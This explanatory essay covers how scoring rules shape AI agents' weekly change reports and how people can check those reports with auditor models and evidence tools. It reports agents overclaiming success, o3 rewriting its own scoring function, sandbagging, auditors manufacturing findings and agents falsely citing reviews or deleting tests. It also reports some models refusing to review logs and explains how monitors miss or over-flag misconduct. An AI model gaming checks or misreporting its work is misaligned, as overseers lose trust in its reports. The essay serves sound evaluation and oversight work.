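Once scoring rewarded systems for staying silent on days without news, some teams tried to predict those days. In *Silent Day Detection in Real-Time Summarization Track*, Lu, Yang and Fang trained a classifier to decide at the end of each day whether a topic had had any news. Ordinary search scores had misled earlier systems. For the topic "cancer and depression", a day full of tweets about only one of the two could score highly because each word is distinctive. The classifier instead checked whether the topic's words appeared together in the top results.

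Their best alert entry scored 0.3226 under the proportional rule, against a median of 0.2194. By the same calculation as before, it sent something on about 52 silent days, and under the all-or-nothing rule it would have come first. The detector doesn't fully explain this result, because the entry also sent at most one tweet per topic per day. Another entry used the same classifier with broader searches and up to ten tweets a day, and scored only 0.2025.

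A more cautious version of the classifier had done better on data from earlier years but did worse in 2017, scoring 0.2907. Lu and colleagues suspect it did worse because silent days had become rarer, falling from 24.7% of days in 2015 to 17.7% in 2017. An agent tuned on a year with few changes could likewise miss some when they become more frequent.

Hubert, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About TREC RTS*, found several flaws in the scoring, the most basic being that it hardly rewarded coverage. They entered a very simple system that, for each topic, sent only the first tweet of the day containing all of the topic's words. It came second in the 2017 ranking by live users and fourth in the ranking by assessors. When they cut the 2016 entries to one randomly chosen tweet per topic per day, the average score was at least as good as when they kept three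 or more of the best tweets. A score with this flaw would reward the rule-watching agent for reporting only one rule change in a week that had three.

Two other flaws would affect recurring reports. The scoring program assigned each tweet to the day it was published, not the day a system sent it, so a system could send yesterday's tweet on a silent day and still receive full marks for silence. This was rare in 2016 (53 of 45,751 tweets), but if a score for weekly reports had the same flaw, it would not penalize presenting old news as new. The program also ignored tweets that no assessor had judged. Hubert and colleagues rescored each 2016 entry as if it were new, treating the tweets that only it had sent as unjudged, and the entry rose by 2.1 places on average. A grader who skips items that are hard to verify would favor invented findings in the same way.

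They also point out that whether a day is silent depends on the system. Repeats count as irrelevant, so if a day's only news is something a system has already sent, the day is silent for that system but not for one that missed the news earlier. A grader therefore can't label a week "quiet" for every agent in advance. If an agent missed a rule change in March, reporting it in April is late but still useful, while an agent that reported it in March should write "no change" in April.

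### When reporting pays

Any score sets a level of confidence above which an agent gains by reporting an item. Suppose the rule-watching agent has found a possible change and the probability that it is real is $p$. A true item gains $b$ points, a false one costs $c$, and leaving the item out scores zero. Reporting then earns $pb - (1-p)c$ on average, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

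With $b = 1$ and $c = 3$, the agent should report only items it considers more than 75% likely to be real. Reporting an item with a 60% chance of being real would lose 0.6 points on average. An earlier TREC contest awarded two points for each relevant document and subtracted one point for each irrelevant document, and TREC's *Filtering Track* notes give the resulting probability threshold as 0.33.

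The penalty for a false item should include the attention it uses up. *Update Delivery Mechanisms for Prospective Information Needs* (Lin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2018) found that users bombarded with notifications were less likely to read updates on their own initiative.

For a compliance team, though, leaving out a real change is also harmful. If a missed change carries a penalty of $m$, the threshold falls to $c/(b+c+m)$. With $m = 4$ and the other values unchanged, the agent should report anything more than 37.5% likely to be real. If the operator penalizes only false alarms, the agent will withhold too much.

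An all-or-nothing rule like ELG-1 sets a different threshold, because it pays for silence. Suppose silence earns 1 in a quiet period and 0 otherwise, while a report with news earns $g$ on average in a period with news and 0 in a quiet one. If the probability of news is $q$, silence earns $1-q$ and reporting earns $qg$. Reporting pays when

$$q > \frac{1}{1+g}$$

The threshold would be 50% if every report in a week with news earned full marks ($g = 1$), and 80% if the reports were mediocre and earned 0.25.

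This explains much of TREC's history. In 2015, 75.3% of topic-days had news. A system that sent something every day because it couldn't tell which days had no news needed an average score above 0.33 on days with news to beat a system that sent nothing. In 2017, fewer days were without news, and the threshold fell to 0.21. The later systems may also have been better, but the lower threshold made it easier for them to beat a system that sent nothing.

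For the rule-watching agent, only 23% of weeks have news. Under an all-or-nothing scoring rule, an agent that hasn't looked at the pages scores best by always writing "no change", however good its reports would be.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers lose no points, so $c = 0$ and the threshold for answering is zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a main reason why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. The paper compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses scores higher on these tests because some of its guesses are right.

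They also give an example in which permission to stay silent didn't help. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the main benchmarks are scored, since a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing. Under their proposal, each question would include the confidence a model should have before answering, and the penalty for a wrong answer would be set to make that the best threshold. This uses the first threshold above, but starts with the desired confidence and calculates the penalty. Their argument explains how scoring can encourage guessing, but it doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination results from it.

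On quiet days, ELG-0 has the same defect as these tests, since it doesn't penalize false items or reward reports of no change. A correct "no change" report should get full marks because it isn't an admission of ignorance. An admission such as "I could not read the page" should get fewer marks, but more than a false claim.

### Why paying for "no change" is not enough

Rewarding a correct "no change" report removes one reason to invent news, but it also rewards an agent that writes "no change" without checking. A simple calculation illustrates when checking is worthwhile, though it is not a measured result.

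Let looking cost $k$ points per period, for example because the developer charges the agent for each tool call. A caught change earns $B$, a missed one costs $M$, and a correct "no change" earns $R$. Changes that the grader knows about occur in a share $s$ of periods. Assume that an agent that looks always catches these changes and never raises a false alarm, and that the grader can't see whether it looked. Then

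$$\text{looking earns } sB + (1-s)R - k$$

$$\text{not looking earns } -sM + (1-s)R$$

Looking is better when

$$s(B+M) > k$$

The reward for "no change", $R$, cancels out because both agents receive it in every quiet week. Raising it therefore gives neither agent a reason to open the pages. That incentive comes only from changes that the grader knows about.

With $B = M = 3$ and 12 known changes a year, searching is worth up to 1.4 points a week. But a grader often knows about a change only if somebody else noticed it. If the grader learns of only one change a year, searching is worth 0.12 points a week, and an agent does better by not searching if the effort is equivalent to losing 0.2 points. Planting a change in one week of each month would raise the value of searching to 1.5 points a week, provided the agent can't tell which weeks contain one.

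The grader could also reward "no change" only when the coverage record shows that the agent opened every page. This would catch an agent that does nothing, but an agent can easily open pages without reading them, so the planted changes are still necessary.

Two ways of scoring a year with 40 quiet weeks and 12 changes illustrate how the choice of points affects the ranking. Both give 1 point for a correct "no change". The all-or-nothing rule also gives 1 point for a caught change, while the weighted rule gives 3 and subtracts 3 for a missed change or a week with false news. Neither rule accounts for the resources used for searching.

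| Agent | All-or-nothing | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "no change" every week without looking | 40 | 4 |
| Searches, catches 11 changes, reports false news in 10 quiet weeks | 41 | 30 |
| Searches, catches 11 changes, reports false news in 2 quiet weeks | 49 | 62 |
| Searches, catches 11 changes, reports false news in every quiet week | 11 | −90 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, the second agent scores only one point more for a year of searching than for doing nothing, and any realistic deduction for the search would make it the worse choice. The weighted rule gives the two clearly different scores.

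A larger reward for "no change" can discourage searching if an agent that searches also raises false alarms. Suppose the operator increases the weighted rule's reward for a correct "no change" from 1 point to 3. The agent that never looks would then score 84, and the second agent 90. The second agent's lead shrinks from 26 points to 6 because each false alarm now forfeits a reward of 3 points instead of 1.

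The points in this example are arbitrary. An operator could set them by asking the compliance team how many false alarms it would tolerate to avoid one missed change. Scoring also requires the right answer for each week, so this method suits replays of past weeks better than live reports.

### Training models to admit failure

Developers have changed rewards along similar lines and measured what happened, though on questions and coding tasks and not on recurring reports.

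OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking with rewards for admitting that some tasks were impossible, and it also deceived less than o3 outside the tests with broken browsing tools. On coding tasks, 17% of gpt-5-thinking's answers were deceptive, compared with 47% of o3's. In a sample representing ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rates were 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% for o3. The improvement seems to have carried over to normal use, although it was proportionally smaller there.

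A quiet week differs from an impossible task because the agent can do everything it was asked to do and accurately report that nothing changed. A model that has learned to report a broken tool may not have learned to submit a nearly empty report after a successful search. Training it to do so would require including quiet weeks among the tasks and giving full marks for a correct "no change" report.

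Research suggests that models become worse at declining unanswerable questions when their training leaves such questions out. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that ordinary reinforcement training could cut the rate at which models declined these questions by more than 80%. When they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable math problems, the models recovered much of their ability to decline and lost little accuracy on solvable problems. By analogy, including a modest share of quiet weeks in training might be enough to teach agents to report "no change", but nobody has tried it.

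*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward itself, giving a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a false answer. Under these scores, the model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Training with this reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, across four sets of factual questions. An agent trained with the same reward on weekly reports might still learn to decline too readily, because declining scores 0 whether or not it searched first.

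These thresholds also work only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 90% confident in findings that are right half the time will report too much under any of these rules. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues (2025) had models state a confidence with each answer and added a penalty for the gap between that confidence and the outcome. The models' confidence became much more accurate, and their answers were no less accurate.

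In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) take a different approach and separate the reward for admitting a fault from the reward for the work. After gpt-5-thinking answers, it writes a *confession*, an account of where it did and didn't follow its instructions. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The training made the confessions only modestly more honest, since the model often confessed when asked even without it.

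The rule-watching agent could write a similar account of which pages it had not read, and a program could score it against the coverage record. The agent could then disclose a skipped page without losing any reward. This score alone wouldn't encourage it to open the page, so the agent must also be rewarded for catching changes. A confession also can't reveal a mistake that the agent hasn't noticed, such as Claude Fable 5's omission of the experiments from its own checklist.

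### Overclaiming in later models

Models released after this work still misreport what they have done. All three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench misled the reader in at least 90% of the reviews they left incomplete. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors found in coding work. Anthropic now measures "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 models.

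The problem also appears outside tests. According to the same paper, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. Because this is a share of episodes rather than sessions, it doesn't give the chance that a session contains a false report.

None of this proves that the rewards for honesty failed, since the later models might have overclaimed even more without them. OverclaimBench also tests a different situation from a broken browser, because its agents could have finished the work and many didn't. A reward for admitting that a task is impossible gives a model little practice at admitting that it stopped early. An operator choosing a model for weekly reports should therefore test whether it admits both, using some pages that fail to load and others that are long and tedious.

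## Checking a report before acting on it

Even an agent that passes its tests will send some wrong reports, so someone has to decide each week whether to act on the latest one. For the rule-watching agent, a compliance officer could do this in about 4 minutes a week, plus 10 minutes for each claimed change. These times are estimates, and nobody has tested the whole routine.

### Checking a claimed change

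Suppose the agent reports that Regulator B now requires companies to keep customer records for six years. The officer takes four steps:

| Step | Minutes | What the officer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Open the rule page on the regulator's own site and find the wording | 2 | The page requires six years |
| Compare the page with the previous saved copy | 3 | The old copy also requires six years, and only a heading has changed |
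| Search earlier reports for the rule's reference number | 1 | The agent reported the rule in March |
| Compare whatever did change with the written threshold | 4 | A new heading adds no duty |

An officer who stopped after the first step would have confirmed the finding, because the rule exists and the agent quoted it correctly. Only the old copy and the March report show that the finding isn't new. The March report alone wouldn't be enough to dismiss it, since a regulator can amend the same rule twice under one reference number.

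If the wording isn't on the regulator's site, the officer should look at the copy the agent downloaded before concluding that the agent invented it. The regulator may have edited the page since Monday, or the agent may have received an outdated copy.

### Checking a "no change" report

The officer first compares the coverage record with the list of required sources, which takes about a minute. Each page needs an entry showing that it loaded and returned about as much text as usual. If the record listed only page names, the officer couldn't tell when the agent had opened a page but barely read it.

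The officer then picks one of the three pages at random and compares it with the copy from the last time a person checked that page. This takes about three minutes and reveals any change the agent has missed since that check. If the officer used last week's copy instead, there would be only a one-in-three chance of picking the page with a missed change in the right week. With one random page a week, the chance that a given page goes unchecked for eight weeks is $(2/3)^8$, or about 4%.

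With only three pages, checking them in turn works even better than choosing at random. Random choice is more useful for long lists because it also gives an estimate of the share of pages with a missed change. If an agent watches 200 pages and the officer finds no missed change in 60 random checks, probably fewer than 5% of the pages have one.

A report with news about Regulator B still marks the other two regulators as NO CHANGE, so the officer should make these checks every week. If an agent reports news in 21 weeks of the year and is wrong in 10 of them, checking its reports would take the officer about seven hours a year, including 100 minutes on the false reports.

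Programs can do the comparing and searching. Whether a second model can take over the judgment is less clear.

### Agents assigned to disprove a finding

Agarwal had agents attack each other's findings during a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard. In the final version of the method, called Refute-or-Promote, several agents search different parts of the code for possible flaws. Each candidate then goes through four stages:

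- **Stage A:** One agent argues that the flaw is real and two try to disprove it. The two opponents see only the claim, so that the first agent's reasoning can't sway them.
- **Stage B:** Two agents argue for the flaw and three against it. Some know the whole history of the candidate and others only the claim.
- **Stage C:** An agent tests the flaw by running the software, and others challenge its severity rating. They lowered the rating in 8 of 9 measured cases.
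- **Stage D:** A model from a different company's family reviews a short summary with fresh eyes.

The process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. In the two projects where Agarwal applied the settled method from the start, it rejected 25 of 30. The search led to four officially numbered vulnerabilities and cost about $250, not counting Agarwal's time.

These rejection rates don't measure accuracy, because a process that rejected everything would score 100%. Agarwal didn't measure how many real flaws the agents rejected, but they unanimously rejected at least one, in the color-management library lcms2, because it seemed to need at least 174 MB of input to trigger. After Agarwal overrode them, an agent with different instructions found a way to trigger it with 4.8 KB, and the flaw became one of the four vulnerabilities.

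Ten reviewing agents made the opposite error when they endorsed an OpenSSL flaw that did not exist. It came from an early search in which more than 80 agents accepted the flaw. It would have let an attacker decrypt messages by sending altered copies and watching how OpenSSL responded. The agents assumed that an altered message with valid formatting would yield the real key. It actually yields a wrong key, which fails in the same way as a badly formatted message, so the attacker learns nothing. An agent with no memory of the discussion compiled OpenSSL, ran three test cases, and found that the responses were identical.

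The 80 agents' failure came before the method was finished, and it led Agarwal to make the practical test compulsory. It still shows why a vote among models is weak evidence. Models trained on similar data make similar mistakes, and Agarwal cites research in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong.

A practical test can also mislead. A test of the encryption library wolfSSL seemed to confirm a leak, but it had detected a value that the test itself had computed.

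The officer can check a change reported by the rule-watching agent by comparing the old version of the page with the new one. A second model can help if it receives only the claim and both versions, and has to quote the words that changed. The officer should also get a list of the claims it rejects, because otherwise it could remove a real change without the officer knowing.

### Auditors that read the agent's logs

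Another model could also check the agent's account of its own work. Hall and Thompson (2026) tested this in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using logs of agents' work that people at METR had labeled. The auditors, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, looked for *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming, and *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports that GPT-5 caught about 98% of the reward hacking. Some cases were blatant, such as one in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and explained this in its reasoning. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers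 had told the models to sabotage the task and then deleted the instruction from the logs.

OpenTools also gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, so 60% of the flags would be false. A 98% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate would produce about that ratio if one log in 30 contained reward hacking. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but unsuitable when someone needs to catch nearly every case. An operator could therefore use one to compare two reporting agents over a year of logs, but shouldn't rely on it to clear each Monday's report. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs, though a different prompt might have worked.

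An auditor can also be too lenient. METR (2026) investigated an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents, which left about 1,300 very long transcripts. METR had to give much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", at a cost of roughly $400,000. According to Semafor, one of METR's agents did not clearly identify the use of stolen credentials as malicious. Another suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was a message board where the attacking agents were plotting together.

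A confident sentence such as "all three pages read in full" could mislead an auditor of weekly reports in the same way. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a useful precaution, which was to give monitors a log recorded by the host computer and mark everything the agent had written as untrusted. The paper also tested whether monitors could distinguish cheating from honest failure, and the more capable monitor did so better. A less capable auditor of weekly reports might mistake an honest NOT READ for misconduct.

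### Auditors that manufacture findings

An auditing agent also has to report what it finds, so it too can invent problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. They first rewarded it for how concerning the results looked, then tried a reward for targets that always had something to find. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to "manufacture alarming findings" or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

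Two changes fixed most of this. A judge compared pairs of investigations instead of scoring each one alone, and half of the training targets had nothing wrong with them. The auditor's score for avoiding false positives then stayed above 99%, and its audits were slightly better than those of the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can produce manufactured findings, although rewarding a model for raising alarms is cruder than what a sensible operator would do with a weekly report. It also suggests that it helps to include cases with nothing to report in training.

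Auditors without this special training also raise many false alarms. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, collected 96 projects by automated research agents, each with a written report and its code. People found that 28 of the reports didn't match the code, for example because the program used a different method from the one described. Three auditors, all running GPT-5.4, then looked for such mismatches. These counts follow from the accuracy and recall that Shen and colleagues give for reading the code without running it:

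| Auditor | Mismatched projects caught | Sound projects flagged | Share of flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit, adapted from an earlier tool | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | 70% |
| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 71% |
| ReAgent, the researchers' own system | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 41% |

Codex's flags were no more accurate than flagging every project, which would have been wrong 71% of the time. ReAgent did much better. It lists a report's specific claims and then looks for the code behind each one, which leaves less room for general suspicion.

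The comparison is somewhat harsh because one doubtful detail was enough to flag a whole project. Some of the 68 "sound" projects may have had mismatches that people missed, as Farrag found with the code-review benchmarks.

Running the code wasn't enough to catch every mismatch either. In 33 projects the reported numbers could be reproduced, but in 8 of those the code didn't match the description. ReAgent found 7 of the 8 by reading the code. Shen and colleagues found that ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the results of running it for 71% of projects, compared with 35% for Codex.

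An operator can measure an auditor's errors before relying on it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) takes 50 claims from a report, corrupts some of them, and gives the auditor all 50 with the underlying files. A compliance team could do the same with old reports, much as it plants changes to test the reporting agent.

### Tools that tie each claim to its evidence

Some tools make the evidence easier to find and leave the judgment to a person. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that records an agent's session and draws it as a graph. Links such as "supports" and "checked by" connect each claim to the actions, files and tests behind it. In one demonstration, an agent analyzed air-quality data, and a reviewer could trace its conclusion back through a plot and a table to the script that produced them.

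Kim and colleagues give two such demonstrations but do not measure accuracy. LEDGER copies the underlying records, but a model decides how to group and link them, and the researchers warn that its choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". A reader should therefore use a link to find the record, then judge the claim from the record.

Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested a system that judges whether the packet of evidence supplied with a claim supports it. The system was right for 67.6% of 2,335 claims from public fact-checking collections, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that had a problem, but also 295 of the 900 that were well supported.

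Most of the claims in that test were bad, which makes the system look better than it is. If only one claim in ten were bad, about 77% of the claims the system sent back would be sound. It would also miss about one bad claim in nine.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their rule-based checker for numbers with a language model given the same evidence. The model confirmed more of the correct numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many numbers from the wrong place as the checker did. They recommend using the two together. For a weekly report, the checker could approve the numbers it can clearly confirm, and the model could suggest likely sources for the rest, for a person to confirm.

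The main problem with using these tools on recurring reports is that they don't check whether a finding is new, and better accuracy wouldn't fix that. Even a perfect check of claims against their sources would pass the six-year rule, because the page the agent opened contains it. Showing that the rule isn't new requires the old copy of the page and the list of past findings. Tools for research agents often have the same gap. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

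Importance is even harder to check against a source. A page can prove that a regulator moved a filing deadline, but not that the company files that form. A model can compare the change with the written threshold if the prompt describes the company's business. The officer should still make the final decision about whether the change is important, at least until a replay test shows that the model can do so reliably.

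### Signs that a report needs a closer look

A report may also cite a check by another agent, but that citation is only as reliable as the record of the check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some falsely claimed that review agents had approved their work. One said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted a test it couldn't convert.

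None of the signs below proves that a report is wrong, but each has a quick check.

| Sign in the report | What it may mean | Quickest check |
|---|---|---|
| A finding without a date or reference number | The agent invented it or found it on the wrong page | Search the rule page for the key phrase |
| "Revised" or "updated", without the old wording | The agent inflated a typo fix | Compare the two saved copies |
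| "Continues" or "remains a concern" | The only evidence is the agent's own earlier report | Look for a new document dated this week |
| Exactly three findings every week | The agent is filling slots in a template | Count the findings in the last ten reports |
| A surprising jump in a number | The agent compared the wrong region or period | Open both figures and read their labels |
| "All sources reviewed", without a count | The agent skipped some sources | Compare the coverage record with the source list |
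| NO CHANGE for a page that returned unusually little text | The agent received a login page or a cut-off copy | Open the downloaded copy |
| "Confirmed by a second agent" | The review never happened or covered something else | Find the reviewer's own output in the log |
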